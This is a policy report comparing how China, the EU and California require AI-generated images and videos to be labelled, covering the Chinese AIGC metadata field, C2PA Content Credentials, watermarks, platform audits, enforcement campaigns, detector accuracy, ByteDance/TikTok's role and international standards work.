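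Many platforms compress or resize uploads, which changes the hashed bytes, so they already need a new signature to pass on working Content Credentials. Keeping the AIGC field up to date would then add little work. The main burden would be running a secure signing system for millions of files, which no Chinese rule requires platforms to have.

A watermark avoids the hash problem. If ExampleAI embeds one in the pixels before signing, the platform can rewrite the metadata without affecting the watermark. The editor could then use the watermark to confirm the picture's origin if she has access to the right detector.

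### Would either label satisfy the other side's rules?

An unsigned AIGC field would not meet the Article 50 Code. IPTC quotes the Code's requirement that signatories sign the recorded information, and time-stamp it where the system has access to the time, "in a secure and tamper-evident manner". The unsigned field also has no entry for the time. The Code also requires a watermark for images, which is optional under GB 45438-2025.

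ExampleAI might be able to strengthen the field enough to satisfy the metadata part of the Code by putting a digital signature in ReservedCode1, adding a time stamp and giving the public a free way to check the result. Such a field would cast doubt on IPTC's view that only C2PA's technology fits the Code's description. Even a company that has not signed the Code would struggle to show that plain metadata, which anyone can rewrite, is "robust" or "reliable", the words in the AI Act itself.

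Content Credentials alone would not meet GB 45438-2025 either, even though they usually contain more information. The standard's binding annex on metadata format requires a field whose name or keyword includes "AIGC", with entries in the prescribed form. ExampleGen's source type records the same fact under a different name and in a different structure. The company could copy the complete Chinese text into a custom C2PA assertion and argue that the manifest is part of the file's metadata, but a platform following the Chinese image guide would look elsewhere in the file and miss it. ExampleGen would also have to put a visible label on the picture if it offered the service to the public in China and the picture might mislead people.

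California's law is closer to C2PA's format, Content Credentials, which has a place for everything the state's hidden mark must convey. The AIGC field has no dedicated entry for the system's version or the date, so ExampleAI would need to supply them another way, such as a link to a permanent web page.

A company that sells in all three markets can comply by putting several marks on the same picture. ExampleAI could write the AIGC field, sign Content Credentials, embed a watermark and print a visible label. The European Commission says that signing the Code offers a predictable route to compliance regardless of where a company operates. But ExampleAI would be meeting each set of rules separately, and no regulator would have accepted a label made for another.

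The Code may partly protect the AIGC field in Europe, even though the field does not satisfy the Code. Signatories have a duty to preserve metadata that follows an open standard. If someone uploads ExampleAI's picture to a signatory's editing tool in Europe, that duty may cover the AIGC field, because China's standard is public and its image guide uses XMP, a common format. The tool's provider could object that a Chinese national standard is not "open" in the sense the drafters meant. Even if the duty applies, the tool could keep the field without reading it, so its user would not be told that the picture came from an AI system.

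### No common translation table

A published mapping from each AIGC entry to its nearest C2PA equivalent would help software developers support both formats, but the main documents on both sides do not contain one. C2PA's July 2026 guide to labelling AI content mentions neither GB 45438-2025 nor the AIGC field. The Chinese standard, in Geopolitechs' translation, does not mention C2PA, and the only outside standard it relies on is for encoding Chinese characters. A company may have written a mapping for its own products, or published one that attracted little notice, but neither standard directs developers to one.

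Much of the mapping would be simple. To convert ExampleGen's record for a Chinese platform, software could set Label to 1, copy the company's name into ContentProducer and use the C2PA identifier as the content number. The conversion would lose the edit history, the time and the signature because the AIGC field has no dedicated entries for them, although its optional security entry could hold a new signature made for it.

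Converting a Chinese label to C2PA raises a question of responsibility. C2PA already provides for source material that arrives without a manifest. A company that uses such a picture can record it as an ingredient and declare its source type, but it has to sign that declaration. If it relied on an unsigned AIGC field, it would be signing a statement that anyone could have forged. It could instead quote the Chinese entries as information it had gathered but did not vouch for. People could then read the label, but software looking for a source type might not act on it.

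Mapping the values for "possible" and "suspected" needs more caution. Converting a Chinese platform's suspicion into "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" would turn a guess into a signed statement of fact. For a sound mapping, someone would have to add a way to express doubt to the source types or to a custom assertion. Bontcheva and colleagues, who drafted the Code, could also take up the problem in Europe, since the AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years.

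## Are the labels applied, and do they last?

AI-generated content often reaches viewers without a label, even in China, where the current rules have applied since September 2025. In a March 2026 audit of five large American-market platforms, the best two labelled 67% of the AI images and videos that a reporter posted, and the worst labelled about one image in seven. Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for Chinese platforms, and the EU's marking duty has covered older systems for only three days. The available evidence shows where labels go missing more clearly than it shows how the three regimes rank.

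### Ten months of the Chinese rules

In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab traced how regulators, providers, platforms and users behaved in the first ten months of the Labelling Measures. She found that providers do label their output, but their commercial interests affect how they do it. Jimeng, an image and video generator that ByteDance calls Dreamina abroad, puts a visible label on files made by free users and leaves it off for paying subscribers. The exception for users who ask for unlabelled output makes this possible. The file should still contain the metadata, but a subscriber who wants to pass off the burning ferry as real starts with an image that has no visible label. Dramart, a ByteDance service for AI short videos, also offers files without a visible label, but explains the legal requirements to users who choose them.

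Platforms fail to label many of the AI videos that users upload. In February 2026, a researcher from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote, the social media platform known in China as Xiaohongshu. In early June, after another enforcement campaign had begun, Qian still found many on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels. Neither researcher reported counting a sample, so we can't calculate a rate from their observations. Qian also looked for videos that were clearly AI-generated, so she would have missed the convincing ones.

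Platforms also mistakenly flag human work as AI-generated. Rednote and Weibo users complain that platforms have flagged text they wrote themselves, especially when it follows a popular template. Digital artists keep finding the notice "may contain AI" on their own work, and some now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they made it. Qian argues that wrong labels and missed labels each lead to more of the other. Wrongly flagged users look for ways to avoid detection, and the tools they find also help people who did use AI.

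The number of uploads makes both errors hard to avoid. Rednote receives more than 9 million posts a day, and people upload more than 130 million videos a day across the Chinese internet. If 8 million of Rednote's daily posts were human-made and a detector wrongly flagged only 1% of them, it would put a false notice on 80,000 posts every day, too many for reviewers to examine carefully.

Some platforms do more than the law requires. From January to April 2026, Rednote dealt with over a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts made with it. Qian attributes this to Rednote's business, which depends on users believing that they are talking to other people. A platform that earns money from traffic may have reason to tolerate more synthetic content, so the same national rules can produce quite different results on different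 platforms.

### What the enforcement figures count

Chinese regulators took their first known action under the Measures within three months. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals for mobile apps that had not labelled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

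A larger action followed in February 2026 against posts on Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat. Li (2026) called it the first major enforcement action disclosed since the labelling mandate (*China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*). The posts included fabricated stories and impersonations of public figures, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026).

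In April the CAC turned to toolmakers, saying that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: Jimeng, the video editor Jianying (a version of CapCut), and Maoxiang, an app for creating virtual characters. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law as well as the labelling rules, which set no fines of their own. It gave no details of the penalties, according to Reuters. Jiang does not say whether the apps had omitted visible labels, metadata or both, so the case does not show whether regulators object to selling unlabelled output as a premium feature.

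The CAC ran a separate campaign for short videos. In March it acknowledged that platforms' inconsistent labelling standards had let AI-generated content, staged scenes and disguised marketing go unlabelled, according to Yang's *China's internet regulator announces new video standards* (2026). MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) reports a month of results from six platforms. In May the regulator told platforms to require users to choose a label before publishing a short video. The options are fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion and "no label required", according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026).

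A broader campaign against AI misuse began in April and ran alongside these actions. Its targets included what the CAC calls "digital swill", meaning AI material with muddled logic or harmful values, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports the results of the campaign's first phase. In November the CAC announced a further round against people who use AI to imitate celebrities, according to Xinhua's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026).

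| Announced in 2026 | What the count covers | Content | Accounts penalised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | AI content published without a proper label | 543,000 items removed | 13,421 | TechNode |
| March | Short videos lacking an AI, fiction or marketing label | 37,000 videos removed, labels added to 600,000 | 3,400 | MLex |
| 7 July | All AI misuse, first phase | 6 million items removed | 26,000 | MLex |
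| 10 July | Short videos breaking any of the labelling rules | 241,000 videos removed, 1.275 million labels corrected or added | 21,000 | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| September | All AI misuse, second phase | 5.61 million items removed | 49,000 | Xinhua |
| November | AI impersonation of public figures | 47,000 items removed | 3,961 | Xinhua |

The February count comes closest to measuring missing AI labels, but many of the posts it covers were also deceptive. The largest totals, from July and September, include violent content and other material that would break the rules even if labelled. The November notice describes cloned celebrity voices used to sell goods and an invented story that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease, but does not mention labelling.

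The short-video figures of 10 July should not be read as AI figures, because every example in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice is a staged drama, such as a fake courier delivering meals with his child in tow or a Bentley driver "rescuing" newlyweds stranded on a motorway. Asia Business Daily's *98,000 Zimeiti Accounts Sanctioned En Masse* presented a penalty on 98,000 accounts as part of a crackdown on illegal AI content, but the accounts' offence was failing to disclose their sources. Some of the accounts did involve AI, and China Daily mentions unlabelled videos of dogs cooking and of primates saving their young from crocodiles.

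These interventions are tiny compared with the number of uploads. At the daily rate Qian gives, people would have uploaded more than 7 billion videos in the nearly two months the July notice covers. Platforms removed or relabelled about 1.5 million, or roughly one for every 5,000 uploaded. This ratio doesn't measure how often labelling fails, because most videos need no AI label and some of the corrected ones were probably older. It does show that regulators and platforms cannot be catching violations one by one.

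Qian thinks regulators tolerate some non-compliance and use recurring campaigns to keep it within bounds. This fits the past year, when penalties came in bursts every month or two and unlabelled videos kept circulating in between. Her view would be hard to prove, because regulators have not said how much non-compliance they would accept. The CAC reported in September that labelling by chatbots including Doubao and Qwen had improved, but Xinhua's version of the announcement gives no measure of the improvement.

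### American-market platforms under voluntary pledges

The best audits of platforms outside China come from Indicator, an online publication about digital deception. For its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. He posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content, then checked which posts got a label. Because he knew that every file was AI-generated, he could calculate the share that the platforms labelled, which no Chinese enforcement figure provides.

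IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* attributes much of the result to which metadata each platform reads. OpenAI and Google record a picture's AI origin in Content Credentials, while Meta records it in ordinary, unsigned photo metadata, using an entry that IPTC defined.

| Platform | Share labelled | Which marks it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
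| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some of Meta's; it apparently does not read Content Credentials |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two companies' marks and missed the third's, which would explain their scores of about two thirds. Pinterest can read Content Credentials, but it could not handle the more complex version that Google uses. The companies' systems were incompatible even though most of the companies belong to the same industry body. Indicator also found that Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to add Content Credentials to images made on its own AI site.

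Meta's entry and China's AIGC field can both be stored in XMP, a kind of photo metadata. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube overlooked Meta's entry even though an international news-industry body had published its definition. If they also overlook the AIGC field, rivalry between the US and Chinese governments need not be the reason.

The March results were an improvement on October 2025, when Indicator published 516 AI posts on the same five platforms and the platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. By March every platform except Instagram had raised its rate. Pinterest's had risen to 67%, and Google was applying Content Credentials more consistently.

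People close to the work disagree about why progress is slow. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally, without showing viewers a notice. He expected more of them to start displaying it. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, says that platforms have the engineers to support C2PA immediately and lack only the will. LinkedIn's record supports him, since it labelled everything from two generators though no law required it. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, concludes that voluntary commitments by these companies "cannot be taken seriously". The audits show that the pledges produced patchy results, but not that a legal duty would have done better, because no platform in the sample was under one that the audit could test.

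### The first tests under the new European and Californian duties

On 12 August 2026, ten days after California's duties for providers began, Indicator published a test of the detection tools that the state now requires. It chose thirteen companies whose traffic, as estimated by web analytics firms, put them above California's threshold of a million users. Indicator found detectors for only six of the companies and fooled five of them. The other seven companies may have been breaking California's law, although the traffic estimates do not prove that the law applies to them.

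That result is weaker evidence about compliance in the EU. By August, 82 companies had signed the provider section of the Article 50 Code, which commits them to offering a detector, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Other providers had to make their output detectable in some way, and those with older systems had until 2 December to do it. No audit done after that date is available yet.

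Labelling works less well for text than for images. On the day the grace period ended, Byrne reported that large companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a passage (*Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2026). Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told Byrne he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

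Future audits of European compliance will also depend on how much access companies choose to give. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 requires output to be marked and detectable but does not require a shared test or an independent audit. It also lets a company control the only tool that can find its mark, so a company could announce a watermark that outsiders cannot properly check. The paper describes two possible futures, one in which independent bodies test watermarks under common rules and another in which marking becomes a "compliance ritual". It argues that the quality of the watermarks will not determine which happens, because access and oversight are the weaker points.

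Famous generators are also the easiest to audit. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that the transparency duties apply to AI systems, such as apps and web tools, not to the developers of the underlying models. A small company that builds an app on another company's model has to mark the output itself if the model doesn't, even if it gives the app away under an open-source licence. A test of thirteen large providers does not measure how many of these small companies comply.

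### How well detectors work when the mark is missing

Once a mark is gone, a platform has to judge the content itself. Laboratory scores overstate how well it can do this. Qian cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on wholly AI-generated images but 55% on real images that AI had partly altered. Guessing would score 50% in a test with equal numbers of real and altered images. She also cites a finding that detectors trained on one generator's images can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models, and more if the files are compressed.

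Tests by journalists gave similar results. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that detectors were better at recognising real images than fake ones. They also did well with genuine videos, such as phone recordings and news clips, but most missed AI edits to real photographs. For example, most judged an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, posted by the White House, to be real.

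Partial edits can be the most damaging fakes, so they matter more than their share of online images might suggest. If someone adds flames to a real photograph of a ferry, the harbour, ship and weather are still authentic, which makes the picture more convincing to people who know the place. A detector also has only a small altered area to analyse.

Detectors also differ in how often they wrongly flag real images as AI-generated. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested several tools on 15 real images. Hive and Sightengine flagged none, AI or Not flagged one, and ZeroGPT flagged three. Fifteen images are too few to rank the tools, but a tool that wrongly flagged close to one in five real images would be useless for automatic labelling.

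All these scores go out of date quickly, because an update to a detector may fix an old weakness and a new generator may create another. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested text detectors in June 2026 and recorded which versions it used, because the detectors' makers can update them without notice.

### Which comparisons the data allow

Indicator ran its October and March audits on the same platforms and in much the same way, so the rates they found can be compared with each other, though not with Chinese enforcement totals. The CAC might remove more posts because of more violations, more inspectors or better detection. To find out whether Chinese platforms label more than American ones, someone would need to post a known set of AI-generated files on both, with the locally recognised metadata intact, and count the notices.

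The evidence suggests that the systems fail at different stages. In Indicator's audits, labels went missing largely because platforms did not read or display marks that were in the files. This failure should be rarer in China, where the law prescribes one metadata format and requires platforms to look for it. Qian describes files that lose their metadata before they reach the platform, sometimes by accident and sometimes because the user removed it. The platform then has to rely on error-prone detectors and human reviewers. But Qian did not inspect the files behind the unlabelled videos she saw, so some may have carried an intact AIGC field that the platform ignored.

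The AI Act does not require platforms that merely host content to read the marks, which is the step where the American platforms did worst. European viewers could therefore see few more notices even if many more files are marked.

California's rules for large platforms start in January 2027 and should allow a cleaner comparison. Indicator could repeat its audit on the same five platforms, using the March 2026 rates as a baseline. A sharp rise after two years of slow voluntary progress would be good evidence that a legal duty increases labelling, and a higher rate only on the platforms' Californian services would be better evidence.

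### Do labels change what viewers believe?

Research is mixed on how much labels affect people's responses to synthetic media. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, summarises studies in which AI labels made people more sceptical of articles and less willing to share them. Adding information to deepfake videos also made viewers less susceptible to the videos' claims. Other studies suggest that labels may do little to make articles less persuasive. RMIT considers it an open question how far disclosure keeps people from being misled.

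These findings need not contradict each other, since trusting an article, sharing it and being persuaded by it are different things. Someone who sees "AI-generated" on the ferry picture may decide not to share it and still think there was a fire in the harbour. A label could therefore slow the spread of a false story but do little to change the impression it left on people who have already seen it.

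Labelling only some AI images may also mislead people. Maurice Jakesch of Bauhaus University in Weimar warned, in a comment reported by IPTC, that inconsistent and incomplete labelling may have unexpected consequences for trust online. One plausible consequence is that people used to seeing AI labels start to treat unlabelled pictures as genuine. On Instagram in March, they would have been wrong about 90 of the 105 AI images.

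Scepticism does harm when the content is true or the label is wrong. "AI-generated" describes how someone made a picture or an article, not whether it is accurate, so the label can make readers doubt a correct weather warning as well as an invented disaster. Any loss of trust unfairly harms the Chinese artists whose drawings carry a false "may contain AI" notice. China's newer label for "fictional or dramatized content" would be more useful to a viewer of the ferry video. But Xinhua reports that uploaders must choose one label from the list, so someone posting an AI-generated video of a ferry fire may be able to disclose the AI without saying that the fire never happened.

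## Have companies and standards bodies connected the systems?

Companies have connected American and European labelling to a useful degree, because many firms sell in both markets and use the same standard, C2PA's Content Credentials. The connection with China is much weaker. ByteDance, which owns Douyin and TikTok, follows Chinese labelling rules at home, while TikTok reads Content Credentials abroad. Huawei and the phone maker vivo belong to C2PA, but none of this appears to have produced the missing mapping between the AIGC field and Content Credentials. International standards bodies have mostly built on C2PA's design.

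### Who signed the EU's Code

The European Commission's published list of signatories to the Article 50 Code had 266 names on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. The provider section had 103 signatories and the deployer section 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed as providers, as did European developers such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Most of the other names are obscure, and some are not AI companies, such as Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, which both signed as providers.

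Lenovo, the computer maker, is the only well-known company with Chinese roots that has signed, and it signed both sections. ByteDance, TikTok, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and Kuaishou do not appear among the signatories. A subsidiary could have signed under an unfamiliar name, but a company that wanted credit with European regulators would have little reason to do that.

The absent companies could still be complying with EU law, since a provider may use its own method. The American companies Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and xAI have not signed either, although Adobe has done as much as any company to promote Content Credentials. Of the eleven companies and broadcasters on C2PA's steering committee, only Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. A Chinese company may have the same commercial or legal reasons as an American one for not signing.

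Staying out of the Code matters more for what happens next. Signatories have until February 2027 to adopt a way of linking their watermark detectors. The Commission also planned two task forces for September 2026, in which signatories would share good practice and comment on how the Code was working. Companies outside the Code can read whatever the signatories publish but have less say in it. If the detectors that European editors use are to recognise a watermark from Alibaba or ByteDance, somebody has to bring that watermark into the arrangement. No large Chinese developer has signed so far, although the list is still open and its provider section has gained about 20 names since August.

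### ByteDance on both sides

ByteDance had a better reason than most companies to connect the two systems, because it runs a large video platform in China, Douyin, and built TikTok for users elsewhere. Around 2023, Douyin and TikTok began requiring creators to label AI-generated uploads. Douyin also published its own standard for visible labels and metadata, but the rest of the Chinese industry had not widely adopted it by May 2024, according to Feng in *TikTok automatically tags external AI-generated content*.

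That month, TikTok instead joined C2PA and the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers* called TikTok the first major social media platform to support the standard. TikTok began checking uploaded images and videos for Content Credentials and labelling the files automatically. According to MediaPost's *TikTok To Label AI Content Using External Metadata*, it also planned to attach credentials to its own AI content and keep them in downloaded files, so that people could check the content with C2PA's public tool.

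ByteDance was now developing two metadata systems. A person familiar with the matter told Feng that the projects were separate, and that Douyin might choose not to use TikTok's tool because the two apps served different markets. A single anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that ByteDance was already handling labelling market by market ten months before China published GB 45438-2025. The mandatory standard therefore cannot have caused the split.

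The Chinese standard has required Douyin to read and write the AIGC field since September 2025. TikTok moved further towards C2PA. It announced on 10 July 2026 that it had gained a seat on C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). C2PA (2026) confirmed later that month that TikTok had moved up from general membership and would help guide technical development.

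By then TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That figure combines labels based on Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations, so it does not measure how often TikTok recognised another company's metadata. Indicator's March audit tested that, and TikTok labelled about a third of the posts.

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* found that the overseas version of Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator, omits the visible label by default, whereas users in China have to request an unlabelled file. The overseas default does not necessarily breach EU law, which requires the provider to add only a machine-readable mark.

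These choices suggest that ByteDance is meeting each market's expectations separately. Connecting the two systems would not be hard for it. Its Chinese generators have to write the AIGC field, so its engineers know where the field is and what it means, and other engineers in the group know how to show a notice on TikTok. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether TikTok already reads the field. A tester could find out in an afternoon by making a picture of the burning ferry with a Chinese generator, confirming that the AIGC field is intact, posting the picture on TikTok without declaring it, and checking whether a label appears. The test would need a plain picture that TikTok's own detector is unlikely to catch, and a copy with the field removed for comparison.

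### Which TikTok joined C2PA

There are now several TikTok companies, and only some of them belong to ByteDance. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. In January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over much of that business. Its official announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX and the software company Oracle as holding 15% each. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and other investors hold the rest.

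TikTok's seat on the C2PA steering committee very probably belongs to a ByteDance subsidiary. C2PA's *Membership* page lists the member as "TikTok Inc." The TikTok USDS Joint Venture is a separate company, which told California's attorney general that it had replaced TikTok, Inc. as provider of the American platform on 22 January 2026. Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* and MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026) both report that ByteDance still wholly owns TikTok's other American entities, though neither mentions TikTok Inc. by name.

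If so, political hostility did not keep ByteDance out of the technical work, since a company owned by the Chinese firm gained a place in the leadership of an American-led standards group two years after Congress tried to force ByteDance out of the American market.

The ownership split limits what the seat can achieve. The joint venture controls trust and safety policy and content moderation for American users, which probably includes decisions about AI labels. The ByteDance entities keep advertising, e-commerce and "global product interoperability", which according to the announcement means that American users still see videos from abroad and can reach an audience there. Fortune (2026) suggests that the venture's limited responsibilities may explain its low price of roughly $14 billion. TikTok Inc. could therefore argue in C2PA for a mapping to the AIGC field but be unable to make the American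 app act on it. ByteDance does not face this obstacle in Europe and most other markets.

### Chinese phone makers and certificate companies

C2PA has other Chinese-linked members besides TikTok. In late November 2026 it listed Huawei, vivo and TrustAsia Technologies, a certificate company from Shanghai, among its 37 general members. Its much longer list of contributors included Huanyu Trust (Beijing) and Shenzhen Guoshi Certification. Huawei belongs to C2PA alongside Google and Microsoft, although the United States has restricted trade with Huawei since 2019.

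The membership has large gaps, though. Xiaomi, OPPO and Honor, which also make phones, are not members. Neither is DJI, which makes drones and cameras, although the Japanese camera makers Canon, Fujifilm, Nikon and Sony all are. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are not members either. On the American side, Apple and Anthropic have also stayed out.

Membership also does not show that a Huawei phone signs its photographs or that a vivo editing app preserves another company's credentials. Phone makers and certificate companies may be more interested in verifying genuine photographs than in labelling AI content, since a camera can use Content Credentials to record that a picture came from its sensor.

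The companies that issue certificates could matter most. If C2PA put a Chinese certificate authority on its trust list, a generative AI company in Hangzhou could buy a certificate in China and have its signature accepted abroad. Joining C2PA does not put a company on that list.

### The work at ISO and JPEG

Countries vote on standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so a standard there would give China's national standards body a formal say that no Chinese company has in a private consortium such as C2PA.

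ISO has a project, ISO 22144, to adopt Content Credentials. The draft describes how to create, sign and check a C2PA manifest, according to *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, a notice from ASIS&T, an association of information scientists. The project was on ISO's fast track, so a successful vote would send it straight to publication. But *Authenticity of information*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives a start date of October 2024 and a draft date of January 2025, and it still showed no finished standard in July 2026. How the Chinese and American national bodies voted does not seem to be public. The draft is a version of C2PA's own architecture, with no sign of a mapping to the AIGC field.

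JPEG Trust has got further. JPEG, the committee behind the common image format, published the first edition of this media authenticity project's core standard in January 2025. A second edition had reached the final approval stage by February 2026, according to *ISO/IEC PRF 21617-1*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS). In *SC 29 Business Plan 2025*, Sullivan (2025), who chairs the committee above JPEG, calls the result fully interoperable with C2PA. His committee, SC 29, has 30 national bodies as full members. It reports to a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that has an American secretariat and was due to discuss his plan in Chengdu in November 2025. Chinese and American experts therefore have regular occasions to meet.

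JPEG Trust also has a feature that might suit China's AIGC field. It collects "trust indicators" about a file, such as who signed it, and lets each user weigh them according to a "trust profile". A newsroom, for example, could use a stricter profile than a photo-sharing site. In principle, a profile could treat an unsigned AIGC field as weak evidence and one with a signature the software can verify as stronger evidence. JPEG is preparing a catalogue of ready-made profiles, but there is no known proposal to include the Chinese format.

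A separate project in SC 29 is defining a common vocabulary for authentic and forged media. ISO lists the project as past the comment period on a committee draft. Shared definitions would make a later mapping between the systems easier to write, especially for the categories of "possible" and "suspected" AI content, which Content Credentials cannot currently express.

### The work at the ITU

In 2024 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in which both governments and companies take part, launched a collaboration on AI and multimedia authenticity with ISO and the IEC. Participants include C2PA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-run institute where Li Qiangzhi works. Li hoped other countries would copy China's labelling standards, so the institute had an obvious reason to propose them there.

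In 2025 the collaboration published a survey of existing standards, available in a bilingual edition as the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*. The survey covers 34 specifications and other documents, including Content Credentials, JPEG Trust, IPTC's photo metadata, a review of watermarks for medical scans, and robots.txt, a file that lists pages web crawlers should avoid. It does not cover GB 45438-2025.

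The staff who compiled the survey may have left out the Chinese format without rejecting it, either because they concentrated on international bodies and industry groups or because they started before China published its standard in March 2025. But the list is broad enough that a determined advocate could surely have got the format included. It seems more likely that nobody pressed for it than that somebody blocked it, though the public documents do not show which.

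Under the ITU terms of reference, all contributions are to count equally in technical work, but the management comes from the ITU, ISO, the IEC, C2PA, JPEG and the Internet Engineering Task Force. This gives C2PA a role in running the collaboration that the Chinese academy is not guaranteed. The group was still active in 2026, when ITU's *Building trust in AI-generated media* referred to a "shared international agenda".

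In January 2025 Huawei and China's industry ministry also proposed an ITU project of their own, on technical requirements for authentic video and audio (ITU, *Proposed new work item on technical requirements of content authenticity*, 2025). The same ministry co-issued the Labelling Measures two months later. The proposal is the clearest sign that a Chinese authority wanted an international standard in this area. Only ITU members can open it, so outsiders can't tell whether it drew on the AIGC format that regulators were then finishing. It is also unclear whether the study group took the project on.

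That study group, which deals with multimedia, has not simply followed JPEG and C2PA either. Sullivan reports that JPEG offered to develop JPEG Trust jointly with the ITU but did not find enough interest. More recent drafts do draw on C2PA. In *Proposed update to the HSTP-MMAuth draft technical paper*, Sodagar (2026), who works for the American audio company Dolby, sets out how to authenticate streamed, broadcast and downloaded media. He takes his definition of provenance from C2PA's specification and does not refer to the Chinese standard. He also assumes digital signatures backed by certificates, which are optional in the AIGC field.

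### Is C2PA an American club?

If American companies control C2PA, low Chinese participation might show only that Chinese companies declined to adopt a competitor's standard. This objection has some force because seven of the eleven steering members are American: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the authentication company Truepic. The others are the BBC, Publicis of France, Sony of Japan and TikTok. C2PA fills steering seats by invitation, takes general members by application and leaves the contributor level open (C2PA, 2025). Each steering member appoints its own representative to the committee under the C2PA charter.

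C2PA's trust list may worry Beijing more than the committee does. If Chinese regulators had ordered companies to use Content Credentials and that list, a mostly American group could have decided which Chinese generators the world's checking software would trust. China has watched Washington cut Huawei off from suppliers, so it would have reason to avoid that.

People outside China have raised a similar concern about control. In a statement that Sullivan quotes, Touradj Ebrahimi, who leads JPEG, promoted JPEG Trust as a standard under international governance "as opposed to a small number of companies or countries". He did not name C2PA, and his group had worked closely with it.

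The objection is weaker on access. C2PA charges no licence fee for its specification, and ByteDance's subsidiary now has a seat on its steering committee. China could also have adopted the file format and kept its own list of approved certificates, and foreign tools could at least have parsed the record. Worries about American control may have contributed to the choice of a separate field, but the CAC's concern with cost and tracing would probably have led to the same choice.

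Moving the standard to ISO would answer only part of the objection. National bodies could vote on future versions, but they would start from a design that C2PA's members had already finished. ISO also charges for many of its standards, and Sullivan says the lack of free publications could hinder adoption. He also warns that a few makers of high-volume products can decide whether a standard spreads. An ISO vote would not require Douyin or Instagram to read the standard's metadata.

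GB 45438-2025 is no more neutral, because foreign governments and companies have no vote on it and Chinese regulators can change it alone. An American platform asked to adopt it could raise the same complaint about control.

### Why the link across the Atlantic is stronger

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on C2PA's steering committee and have signed the EU's Code, so they can put much the same signed metadata in pictures for users in the United States and the EU. European organisations also take part in C2PA. Publicis has a steering seat, the German broadcaster WDR and the camera maker Leica are general members, and the news agencies AFP and dpa are contributors. The link is still patchy, as LinkedIn's failure to recognise Meta's marks showed. The EU and the United States did not negotiate a common label, and neither has agreed to accept a label because it satisfies the other's law.

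Business offers a more direct explanation than alliance or rivalry for why the American and European systems are linked and China's is separate. American AI companies have large European markets to protect. China blocks Google's services and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so neither company has had much need to write an AIGC field for Chinese users. Most Chinese platforms have equally little need to read American credentials, except to catch some imported content. Rivalry may still be the deeper cause, because Chinese censorship and American trade restrictions helped to separate the markets. But it would have worked by removing the demand for a link between the systems, without anyone having to refuse to build one.

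Separate formats are common in media technology, even where national security is not at stake. In video compression, Sullivan notes that a Chinese group developed its own format, AVS3, outside the main international committee, and that an industry consortium, the Alliance for Open Media, did the same with AV1. Devices often support several formats.

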